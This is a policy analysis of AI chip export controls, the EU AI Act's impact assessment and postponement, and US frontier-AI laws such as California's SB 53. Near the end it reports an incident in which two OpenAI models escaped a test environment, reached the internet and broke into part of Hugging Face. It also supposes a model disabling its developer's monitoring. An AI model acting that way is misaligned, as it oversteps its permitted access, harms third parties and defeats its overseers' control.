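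The most ambitious attempt was the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration issued in its last week. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and limited how many most countries could buy, making it harder to build large data centres for Chinese customers. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives May 15, 2025 as both the general compliance date and the comment deadline. Two days earlier, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. An Oracle executive had warned that the rule would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80%, but that forecast can't be tested because the rule was never enforced.

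The gap stayed open for another 18 months, while data centres became a major industry in Malaysia. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion). Chinese demand explains only part of this, and the United States was Malaysia's largest foreign investor. Still, closing the gap in 2026 affected many more people than it would have in 2023, much as Collingridge's dilemma suggests.

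### The rule of November 2026

The rule that finally addressed remote access took effect on November 19, 2026, three days after it was made public. It too was an interim final rule, and *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department relied on a 2018 export control law to issue it without first seeking public comment. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

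The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule itself, has two main duties:

- *Data centres.* Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere in the world, if they know it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. An operator that starts serving such customers later also needs a licence. Operators that already served them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one.
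- *Five more countries.* Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will pass them on. Chips for American-owned companies are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. It counts computing power as large above a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. The rule adds together the chips at linked sites, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading them out.

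Other ways around the rule look more promising. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators, though it would struggle to train one large model that way. The duty does not apply to commercial recommender systems, which choose videos or products for users, so a company might rent chips for its shopping app and train a language model on them at night. It could also move its headquarters to Singapore and hide who owns it. The 90-day period gives existing customers a reason to train as much as they can before it ends. The exemption for American companies will probably help American cloud firms at the expense of Malaysian ones, although the rule's drafters may have wanted that.

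Two weeks is too short to measure any of this, but Malaysian officials have described their first responses. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told data centres on November 18 to comply with the US rules. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he was also asking Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the treatment of services for third parties. On November 24 the United States blacklisted the Singapore company Megaspeed, which it suspects of diverting Nvidia chips to China, and six related firms. Malaysia's trade ministry then arranged for data centres to be told not to host or serve these companies.

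Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament on December 1 that Malaysia had concerns about the restrictions but also needed American investment. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that he would not agree to terms that stopped Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips there for their own markets. This is only a negotiating position so far, but if Chinese firms do start making chips in Malaysia, the American rule will have encouraged a rival supply in Southeast Asia.

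### Did the controls speed up China's own chip industry?

Critics argue that the controls gave China a reason to build its own chip industry and supplied that industry with customers. ASML's chief executive, Peter Wennink, said in April 2021 that if the West cut China off, China could make everything itself in about 15 years. One commenter on the 2022 rule said the rule had already given Chinese materials suppliers "a significant boost". The bureau replied in 2023 that it knew Chinese firms might fill the gap. By the definitions used here, faster growth of Chinese suppliers was therefore an accepted drawback of the 2023 rule, though it may not have been one of the 2022 rule.

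The side effects of the October 2022 rule are hard to isolate because China was already trying to make more of its own chips. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014, and its 2015 industrial plan included a widely reported goal of meeting 70% of its own chip needs by 2025. In July 2022, three months before the rule, the research firm TechInsights found that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made a chip with 7-nanometre technology, a fairly advanced process. The United States had also restricted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so the trend before October 2022 does not show what China would have done without controls.

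Sales at Naura, China's largest maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, grew by 60% in 2021, 52% in 2022, 50% in 2023 and 35% in 2024. Naura was growing at least as fast before the rule as after it, so the growth in the last two years alone does not show that the rule created a boom. However, growth of 50% is harder to sustain in a larger company, and earlier restrictions may have caused some of the earlier growth.

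Evidence from other Chinese industries is mixed. China came to dominate solar panels with plenty of state support and no comparable American ban on selling it the technology. But its new passenger jet, the C919, still flies with Western engines after many years of state support, perhaps because its maker could keep buying them. Chinese internet companies likewise preferred Nvidia's chips while they could get them.

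Several developments support the critics. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre SMIC chip that the 2022 rule should have made difficult to produce. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese engineers had built a prototype of the extreme ultraviolet machines that only ASML sells, though it had not yet produced working chips and the effort had begun about six years earlier. Beijing has also discouraged companies from buying Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to let them have. Ten months after the January 2026 rule, Nvidia's forecast for its next quarter still assumed no data-centre computing revenue from China, according to secwatch.observer's summary of the company's filing, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Critics can blame the controls for this, while defenders can answer that Beijing wanted to be independent all along.

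Defenders of the controls emphasise how much computing power China has had to do without. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chris McGuire, a former official who worked on the controls, estimated in December 2025 that the total computing power of Huawei's AI chips for that year was about 5% of Nvidia's, and forecast a fall to 2% by 2027. Many of Huawei's chips also contained parts that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made for an intermediary, so China could have produced less on its own. Companies would also have had little reason to rent American chips in Malaysia if Chinese ones had been an adequate substitute.

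The two sides often discuss different quantities. Suppose China would get 100 units of AI computing power a year without controls, including 10 from Chinese chips, but gets 40 with controls, including 25 from Chinese chips. The controls would then have cut China's computing power by 60% and multiplied domestic production by 2.5. The evidence to 2026 fits a pattern like this, although nobody knows the real numbers. Whether the tradeoff was worthwhile depends on how soon Chinese production could make up the difference and how much the delay matters for AI.

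### The forecast of American decline

The best-known warning about harm to American firms is a March 2020 study by the Boston Consulting Group for the US semiconductor industry's trade association. American companies then had 48% of the world chip market. The study predicted that within three to five years they would lose 8 percentage points of market share if the existing restrictions on China continued, and 18 points if Washington banned all chip sales to Chinese customers. With less revenue, they would spend less on research and fall further behind.

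The actual restrictions were tighter than in the study's first case and looser than in the second, so the forecast implies an American share between 30% and 40% by 2025. The trade association's own count put that share at about 50% in 2024. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the three months to October 25, 2026, twice as much as a year earlier.

The study's warning about research spending counts as a false alarm, at least for the period it covered. American companies did lose sales because of the controls, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on the H20 in 2025. But demand for AI elsewhere grew so quickly that the losses did not reduce spending on research. Nvidia could also keep selling to China by redesigning its chips to avoid the controls, so its yearly sales there, including Hong Kong, rose from about $7 billion before the controls to $17 billion in the year to January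 2025. The AI boom was very hard to foresee in 2020, but the study could have given a range that allowed for strong demand outside China.

Earlier controls on satellites seemed to support the warning. In 1998, after American companies had helped China investigate failed rocket launches, Congress decided to treat commercial satellites as munitions from March 1999. European manufacturers responded with satellites advertised as free of American parts, and China launched one on a Chinese rocket in 2007. According to industry figures, the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue fell from more than 60% in the late 1990s to around 40% in the following decade. The collapse of the telecoms boom explains some of the decline, but Congress found the case against the controls persuasive enough to allow looser rules in 2013.

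The satellite precedent was a poor guide to how chip controls would affect the American share of the world market, because American AI chips were harder to replace. European companies could already build good satellites, but no company outside the United States made an AI chip that could compete with Nvidia's. American rules also cover many foreign chips made with American technology, so a manufacturer in Taiwan could not simply take over the Chinese market. The precedent was a better guide to China, where buyers had every reason to look for suppliers that Washington could not control.

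| Forecast | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American chip makers lose at least 8 points of market share by 2025 (Boston Consulting Group, 2020) | False alarm: their share rose slightly |
| China could make everything itself about 15 years after a cut-off (Wennink, 2021) | Not yet due |
| China may retaliate with similar trade restrictions (commenter on the 2022 rule) | Correct: licences for gallium and germanium exports from August 2023 |
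| China will flood the market with cheap older chips (commenter on the 2022 rule) | Partly correct: output grew and prices fell, but the cause is unclear |
| The Diffusion Rule shrinks American firms' chip market by 80% (Oracle executive, 2025) | Never tested |
| Huawei's AI computing power falls to 2% of Nvidia's by 2027 (McGuire, 2025) | Not yet due |

Like the cookie warnings, these six are too few to give an error rate. The two commenters also came closer to the truth partly because they predicted only a type of response, which is easier than also predicting its size.

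### What was known when each rule came out

| Effect | Rule | Grade | Method that could have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips with slower links | 2022 | Foreseeable | Red-teaming in the role of a chip designer |
| A chip with low TPP and fast memory | 2023 | Foreseeable, though its importance was not | Asking engineers to design the best chip the draft allows |
| Chinese companies rent chips abroad | 2022 | Foreseeable | Red-teaming in the role of a Chinese buyer |
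| The same | 2023 | Foreseen | Reading the warnings already published |
| Buyers stockpile before a rule | 2022 and 2023 | Foreseen by the bureau | Studying orders before earlier controls |
| Companies halt lawful exports | 2022 | Foreseeable | Confidential trials of the text with a few exporters |
| China restricts mineral exports | 2022 | Foreseeable | A war game with a team playing Beijing |
| Chinese suppliers grow faster | 2022 | Foreseen, though the size is still unknown | Forecasts with and without the rule |

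The grade for mineral exports is based on China's decision in 2010 to hold back rare earth shipments to Japan during a territorial dispute. The grade for the 2023 rule would be "foreseen", because a commenter had raised the possibility of retaliation and Beijing had already begun to require export licences.

The last column does not include a conventional impact assessment. One would have helped estimate lost sales, but most of these effects came from a designer, a buyer or a rival government looking for the best response to a published number. The bureau learned from its first mistake, and the density measure in the 2023 rule anticipated a move nobody had yet made. But it again published an exact number, and Nvidia designed a chip 1.3% below it.

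## What did the EU's assessment of the AI Act miss?

The EU AI Act moved much more slowly than the chip controls, which took effect before the public could comment on them. The European Commission consulted the public in 2020, wrote an impact assessment of about 90 pages, had its Regulatory Scrutiny Board check it twice, and published it with the proposed law in April 2021. Parliament and the member governments adopted the law in 2024.

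The Act bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and requires companies to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include software that screens job applicants and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. The company that develops such a system and puts it on the market, called the provider, must check the training data, document how the system works, make human oversight possible and confirm before sale that the system complies with the Act.

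### Five options and their costs

The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) compared five options with a baseline in which the EU passed no law specifically on AI.

| Option | Maximum compliance cost in 2025 | Cost of verification |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Voluntary label for trustworthy AI | €0 to €3 billion | None |
| 2. Separate rules for particular uses | No estimate | No estimate |
| 3. Binding duties for high-risk AI | €100 million to €500 million | About €100 million |
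| 3+. Option 3 plus voluntary codes for other AI | The same, or up to €3 billion if every firm joined a code | Slightly over €100 million |
| 4. Binding duties for all AI | About €3 billion | €1 billion to €3 billion |

The Commission chose option 3+. It estimated that checking data, keeping documentation and informing users would cost at most €10,780 per system. Firms would do some of this anyway, so the Commission reduced the figure to between €6,000 and €7,000 for a system that cost an average of €170,000 to develop. It rounded this to 4 or 5% of development costs and applied that share to a forecast of up to €65 billion in AI investment, which gave about €3 billion. Finally, it assumed that 5 to 15% of applications would be high-risk.

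The assessment gave no figure for the benefits, such as fewer violations of people's rights. A break-even calculation would have helped. The top estimate for option 3, €600 million including verification, comes to about €1.30 a year for each EU resident. That seems a modest price for safer hiring software and medical devices, although the estimate leaves out the €5,000 to €8,000 a year that the Commission expected each user of a high-risk system to spend on human oversight.

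The European Commission's Regulatory Scrutiny Board rejected the first draft of the assessment in December 2020. According to the Commission's *Regulatory Scrutiny Board Opinion* (2021), the draft did not explain the content of the options or show whether fixed costs would keep small firms out of the market. The board approved a revised draft in March 2021, but still found that officials had not justified or sourced their cost figures. It asked them to explain where and why the figures differed from those in the Commission's *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

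The difference can be very large. The appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risky Business or Safe Bets* quotes the supporting study's estimate of €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for a firm with 50 employees and one product. Much of the gap seems to come from the quality management system, a set of written procedures that providers of high-risk AI must have. The Commission assumed that firms subject to outside checks already had one. It also assumed that any competent firm would test for accuracy and robustness anyway, at €10,733 per system. The lower figure may therefore be about right for an established maker of medical scanners, while a start-up that sells hiring software could face costs much closer to the higher one.

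The board pointed out this weakness before the Commission published the proposal. The Commission could have corrected it in the impact assessment by giving separate estimates for firms that already had the procedures and firms that did not.

### How many systems are high-risk?

The 5 to 15% range was a guess. Officials reasoned that high-risk uses were exceptional and acknowledged that they could not be precise because legislators had not yet settled the list of those uses.

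In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, classified 106 AI systems under the drafts of the law then in negotiation. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and one system might be banned. The classification of the remaining 40% was unclear, so the high-risk share could be between 18% and 58%.

The sample included roughly equal numbers of systems from ten company departments, regardless of how much of the market each department's systems make up. Nine of the ten systems for human resources were high-risk. Without that department, ten of the remaining 96 systems were high-risk, or about 10%, which is in the middle of the Commission's range. The 18% result therefore depends heavily on how much of the AI market consists of software for managing staff.

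The 2026 study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe classified 559 German start-ups and found that 25% were high-risk. It concluded that the Commission's range does not apply to them. But it classified each start-up by its riskiest use of AI, and the start-ups in its data had about four uses each. If 7% of uses were high-risk and were spread randomly across firms, the share of firms with at least one would be 1 − 0.93⁴, or about 25%. Risky uses probably cluster in the same firms, so the share of uses that are high-risk is likely between 7% and 25%.

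Neither study accounted for an exemption that legislators added for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks. The exemption will lower the share further, so the Commission's guess may still be right.

The 42 unclear cases are stronger evidence of a problem. For example, appliedAI could not tell whether software that predicts when a machine needs maintenance is a "safety component" if it is not part of the machine. It published this finding in March 2023, more than a year before legislators adopted the Act, so the confusion was foreseen. The Commission's guidelines on what counts as high-risk were still a draft in May 2026, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High Risk* (2026). In July 2026, legislators narrowed the definition of a safety component because the original was not clear enough, as the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation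 (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains.

The Commission could have exposed the confusion at little cost in 2021 by giving several regulators and companies the draft and descriptions of 50 real products, asking each to classify the products independently, and counting how often they disagreed.

### Models with no fixed purpose

In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that could write advertisements, computer code or summaries of job applications. The Commission's proposal came ten months later and contained no duties for such general-purpose models. It based duties on a system's "intended purpose", and GPT-3 had no single intended purpose.

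The gap arose partly because officials looked for risks by examining uses of AI. They drew up the high-risk list by screening a large pool of uses, starting with 132 examples from a draft international standard. This was a sensible way to find applications such as hiring software, but it could not identify a single model on which hundreds of different products might depend.

Suppose a firm with five employees had built a tool for screening job applicants on top of GPT-3. Under the proposal, the firm would have had to show that the training data were suitable, although only OpenAI knew what the data were. The European Commission had evidence that this problem could be common, because its own survey showed that companies bought more of their AI than they developed themselves. Neither of the board's opinions mentioned the problem.

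The public consultation on the proposal closed in August 2021, four months after the Commission made the proposal. In its response, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked legislators to cover general-purpose systems. The Commission could therefore have foreseen the gap when it made its proposal. A red team playing the five-person firm would probably have found it in an afternoon by asking where each required document would come from.

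Legislators changed their approach several times before they closed it:

- *November 2021.* Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, proposed that general-purpose systems should not fall under the Act by themselves. Whoever gave one a high-risk purpose would take on the duties.
- *December 2022.* The member governments agreed to extend some high-risk duties to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had consulted on the details and made an impact assessment. OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier.
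- *June 2023.* Parliament voted for a separate set of duties for "foundation models".
- *November 2023.* France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties on these models.
- *December 2023.* Negotiators agreed on documentation and copyright duties for general-purpose models, with further duties for those that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

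The plan for an impact assessment was dropped along with the governments' 2022 text. No official assessment of the final duties or the threshold seems to have been published. The Commission later explained that the threshold covered the most advanced models of the time, which were GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. That is a reasonable way to choose a starting point, but it does not show how many models would exceed the threshold by the time the duties applied. Analysts could have projected that number in a few days for thresholds of 10²⁴, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, because public databases of training compute already existed.

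In June 2023, researchers at Stanford University showed that outsiders could quickly check AI developers' practices against the draft law. They scored ten developers on 12 requirements in Parliament's draft, for a maximum of 48 points. The best developer scored 36, and a few scored less than 12. The results gave negotiators some idea of how much companies would have to change, although the researchers did not estimate the cost of compliance and the final duties were different.

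It would be unfair to blame the 2021 assessors for failing to predict ChatGPT's popularity, and legislators had good reason to add duties once they saw how quickly people adopted it. But legislators had at least a year to ask for an assessment of those duties, which affected some of the world's largest companies, and their failure to get one was avoidable.

### Why the standards were late

The Act describes many of the duties for high-risk AI systems in general terms, such as an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Technical standards are meant to turn these into specific tests and procedures. Following them is voluntary, but the law presumes that firms following an officially listed standard comply with the duties it covers. Without standards, each firm has to work out what its duties require and defend its interpretation to a regulator.

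In April 2021 the Commission assumed that a large set of standards could be available within three to four years. It expected this to match the time needed to pass the law and prepare for it.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission asks two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025 |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force, with most high-risk duties due to start two years later |
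| April 2025 | The standards bodies miss their deadline |
| August 2025 | Many governments miss the deadline for naming the authorities that will enforce the Act |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes to postpone the high-risk duties |
| July 2026 | The postponement takes effect |

Standards writers therefore had more than five years between the impact assessment and the original start date, much longer than the Commission had thought necessary. But the Commission took two of those years to formally request the standards, and for another year the writers had to work from a law whose text was still changing.

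The cost estimate depended on standards being ready on time. The Commission expected them to spare small firms from having to devise their own procedures, and to let some providers of facial recognition check their own systems instead of paying an outside body. It did not estimate the costs if standards came late. Legislators acknowledged in 2026 that the delays had made the burden "heavier than expected".

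Experience with earlier European laws showed that standards might not be ready in time. The EU adopted its Medical Devices Regulation in 2017 and, after a pandemic postponement, was due to apply it from May 2021. When the Commission published its AI assessment a month before that date, it had not yet listed any standards under the regulation. It listed the first few in July. In 2023, while the AI Act was still in negotiation, the Commission postponed cybersecurity duties for wireless devices by a year because the standards were not ready.

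An analyst could have used this record to forecast when the duties could begin. European standards commonly take about three years to write, so standards requested in May 2023 would have been ready around May 2026. If the Commission then needed six months to check and list them, and firms needed a year to adapt, the duties could reasonably have begun in November 2027. Legislators eventually chose to start them in December 2027.

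That close match is partly due to hindsight. The six months and the year are assumptions, and the two precedents are easy to remember because they went wrong. A fair forecast would use every recent request for standards, including those that the standards bodies met on time. Still, the risk of an August 2026 start was clear even without a precise forecast. In December 2022 the member governments asked for 36 months to prepare instead of the 24 that the Commission proposed, which would have moved the start to August 2027. The delay was foreseeable in 2021, and the governments' request suggests that some officials foresaw it before adoption.

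The delay in designating national authorities was also foreseeable, because governments often miss EU deadlines. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for Parliament, lists this delay among the reasons for the postponement. The 2021 assessment estimated that each country would need between one and 25 staff for supervision, but asking each government when it could hire them would have been more useful.

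### The evidence for the postponement

Regulation 2026/1744 delayed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. It delayed the duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the delay was meant to give policymakers more time to produce standards, tools and guidelines.

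The European Commission made no impact assessment for this change. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) describes the amendments as technical and says there were no policy options to meaningfully compare. That is hard to accept, because the Commission's proposal differed from the final law on an important point. The Commission wanted the duties to start when standards or other support became available, with the 2027 and 2028 dates as a limit, but legislators chose fixed dates.

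Company experts help write European standards, so delaying the duties until the standards were ready would have given firms that disliked the duties a reason to work slowly. Fixed dates avoid this and are easier to plan for, but the standards could be late again. Legislators could also have postponed only the duties that depended most on standards and kept the others, such as registration in a public database, on schedule.

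The Commission supplied a staff working document and the results of several consultations, one of which drew 513 responses, instead of an assessment. It estimated that the AI amendments as a whole would save €297 million to €433 million. *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, from the Jacques Delors Centre, a think tank in Berlin, calls the savings estimates for the wider package "overly simplistic and one-sided". That criticism seems fair when applied to the delay. The Commission said it expected no change in the Act's effect on fundamental rights because the scope and requirements would stay the same. But if the Act's duties protect job applicants from discrimination, the delay deprives applicants of that protection for 16 months.

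No systematic data seem to exist on firms that had already prepared, but the supporting study's figures allow a rough calculation. A firm that spent €216,000 to €319,000 in time for August 2026 paid 16 months earlier than necessary. At 3% interest, paying early cost it €9,000 to €13,000. If the final standards require it to redo 30% of the work, it loses another €65,000 to €96,000. A rival that waited avoids both losses. The early firm may gain customers, such as hospitals or banks that want proof of compliance before the law requires it. Its managers may also decide to wait next time, which would make the new deadline harder to meet.

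The postponement also gives companies 16 more months to release high-risk systems under an exemption. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, but systems used by public authorities must eventually comply. A red team playing a software company would release its hiring tool in November 2027, just before the duties begin, and then avoid major redesigns, including some that would make the tool fairer. Researchers could test this prediction by counting product releases in the months before and after December 2, 2027.

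Legislators corrected the timetable before the high-risk duties began, so firms did not face fines for failing to meet standards that did not exist. They used the same amendment to clarify what a safety component is and to ban AI systems designed to produce sexual images of people without their consent. Some people see the delay as a sign that the law is working as it should, and such corrections are close to what Collingridge recommended for young technologies. This is a weak defence of how legislators handled the delay, because negotiators agreed on the new dates only in May 2026, less than three months before the old deadline. Careful firms therefore had to prepare for a deadline that then disappeared. If legislators had planned for late standards from the beginning, they could have made the same correction at much lower cost.

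### Predictions that nobody can check yet

The best-known forecast of the Act's cost came from the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation. In July 2021 it warned that the Act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%. The €31 billion equals 17% of all AI investment in the Commission's higher market forecast for 2021 to 2025 (€182 billion). The 17% is the supporting study's upper cost estimate for high-risk systems in firms that had none of the required procedures. If only 5 to 15% of investment went to such systems, the same calculation would give €1.5 billion to €4.6 billion. The forecast was never tested, because the five years ended before any high-risk duties applied.

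In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act. Within days he said OpenAI had no plans to leave, and in 2025 it signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Calling his warning a false alarm would be unfair, because it was conditional and negotiators changed the Act's requirements after he gave it.

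In 2021, the European Commission thought that AI companies might shift investment towards products outside the high-risk category, and that a few high-risk products might become unprofitable. These were two of the most likely side effects, but the Commission did not estimate the size of either. The start-up study by the appliedAI Institute for Europe found no sign of such a shift in investment. High-risk start-ups had raised an average of €7.2 million each, compared with €5.7 million for low-risk ones. However, the institute collected its funding data in July 2024, the month before the Act entered into force, so investors had seen very little of how the Act would work.

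## What do these methods predict for rules on frontier AI?

The AI Act's high-risk duties have not begun, but a first serious incident has already occurred under American rules on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. California's SB 53 has applied since January 1, 2026. Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and a similar Illinois law also starts that year. Six companies have also made voluntary promises to the White House.

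| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | The same | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX |
| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | The same, plus registration | Internal safety team, outside auditor, internal standards |
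| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | No reporting deadline |
| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None |

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) lists New York's fines. Both states exempt incident reports from public records law, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) explain.

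The accord dates from September 2026 but had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. The companies agreed to form a safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. Each company also "will aim to" have an independent board committee review its compliance by January 31, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in the Jerusalem Post. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

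Federal politicians have tried to override the state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, describes the federal government as actively opposed to state rules on frontier AI. But New York was still preparing for January in mid-November 2026, when its attorney general announced an enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). California's law lets the state's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, accept a federal reporting rule that is at least as strict.

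California's AI safety law, SB 53, is likely to change soon because of a breach in July 2026. Two OpenAI models escaped a test environment, reached the internet and broke into part of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, from the legal research institute LawAI, reports that about 1,200 AI agents were involved and 700 of them took part in the attack. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the breach did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI disclosed it anyway.

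### How a training-compute threshold ages

A developer can estimate training compute before it starts training, which makes it a convenient threshold. A common approximation is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or parts of words it learns from. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ operations, just over the 10²⁶ threshold.

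Developers can get similar abilities from a much smaller training run through distillation, in which a small model is trained on a large model's answers. Training a small model with 50 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3% of the threshold. The small model may come close to the large one at the skills its developer cares about, though it will not match it at everything.

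Training also becomes more efficient while the threshold stays the same. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance in language models halves about every eight months. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁷ operations to train today would take 10²⁶ in about 27 months. Epoch's uncertainty range of 5 to 14 months per halving would put that date 17 to 47 months away.

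A developer can also use more compute when the model answers, by letting it reason longer or try many solutions. In another study, from 2023, Epoch found that on some tasks a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the training compute if it used 10 to 100 times as much compute on each answer. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations could then match one trained with 5 × 10²⁶ on those tasks. Nobody can add this compute to the total before training, because users decide later how long the model works on their questions.

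None of this requires a developer to try to avoid the law. Nvidia redesigned its chips because it would have lost sales of any that crossed the export threshold. A developer that crosses 10²⁶ operations mainly has to publish documents and report incidents, so it has little reason to train a weaker model instead. Deliberate avoidance would become much more likely if legislators attached an expensive duty, such as a licence, to the same threshold.

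Critics foresaw the general problem. Newsom warned in his 2024 veto message that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the largest ones, but the law he signed a year later kept the 10²⁶ figure. New York legislators anticipated distillation in particular, and the bill they passed in June 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. However, Bot Mutiny's account of the final law mentions only training compute.

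Outsiders also could not tell whether the law covered the most widely discussed model failure of 2026, the Hugging Face breach, a difficulty that received less attention. LawAI found no public data showing whether the internal model mainly responsible had passed 10²⁶ operations. That question comes before whether the breach was serious enough to report.

According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, California's Department of Technology must review the definition of a frontier model every year from January 1, 2027. The department can only advise, so changing the threshold takes a new law. LawAI would instead attach the reporting duty to the developer, so a company with one frontier model would have to report incidents involving any of its foundation models. This would solve the problem of distillation within large companies, but it would still miss a newcomer that reached the same abilities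 without training a model above the threshold.

### Internal use before release

SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. A duty triggered by release makes internal use more attractive, but how much more depends on the duty. If a finished model would earn $500 million a month, each day of delay would cost about $17 million. If the report costs $1 million, no sensible developer would hold the model back to avoid it.

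Now suppose the law required outside approval before release, and approval took three months. The developer could still use the model internally from the first day to write code and help design its successor. If the model was worth more as a research tool than as a product, the developer might never apply for approval. A strict rule on release could therefore keep the most capable models inside companies, where the public and most regulators know least about them.

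Legislators saw part of this problem. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, wrote in July that SB 53 would force companies to publish risk assessments for models they used internally, which no major developer was doing. The legislature then dropped that requirement. Under the final law, large developers instead send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, usually every three months. LawAI points out that a company can limit what the state learns by assessing these risks less thoroughly, so the law now gives companies a mild reason not to investigate.

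The Hugging Face breach began in the period before release, which rules triggered by a model's release don't cover. OpenAI said the main model involved was "not intended for public release". The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale on July 9, while the incident was under way. Whether OpenAI had to report the incident in Europe may have depended on that release, because the AI Act applies mainly to models on the EU market.

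According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI asked California in August to extend SB 53, a law it had opposed, to models in training and evaluation. But its proposed definition is narrow, covering only conduct that could get past a third party's security and compromise that party's confidential information. A model that disabled OpenAI's own monitoring without touching anyone else's systems would not be covered.

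Companies tested models internally long before SB 53 existed, and the duty it imposes at release is light, so their internal use of models doesn't show that the law pushed them towards it. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing the time between the end of training and release for models finished before and after January 2026, though companies seldom publish the date training ended.

### Safety promises and the auditors who check them

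Large developers must publish a safety framework and then follow it. According to the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis, the bill set no particular standards for the framework's content. Developers only had to say whether and how they managed catastrophic risks.

Suppose one company promises to publish an assessment of loss-of-control risk with every new model, and another promises to "consider such risks where appropriate". Only the first promise is specific enough that a prosecutor could easily prove a company broke it. When the first company's lawyers next revise its framework, they will want to make the wording vaguer, like the second company's. Every company could then truthfully say that it had followed its framework, but the compliance would be in form only.

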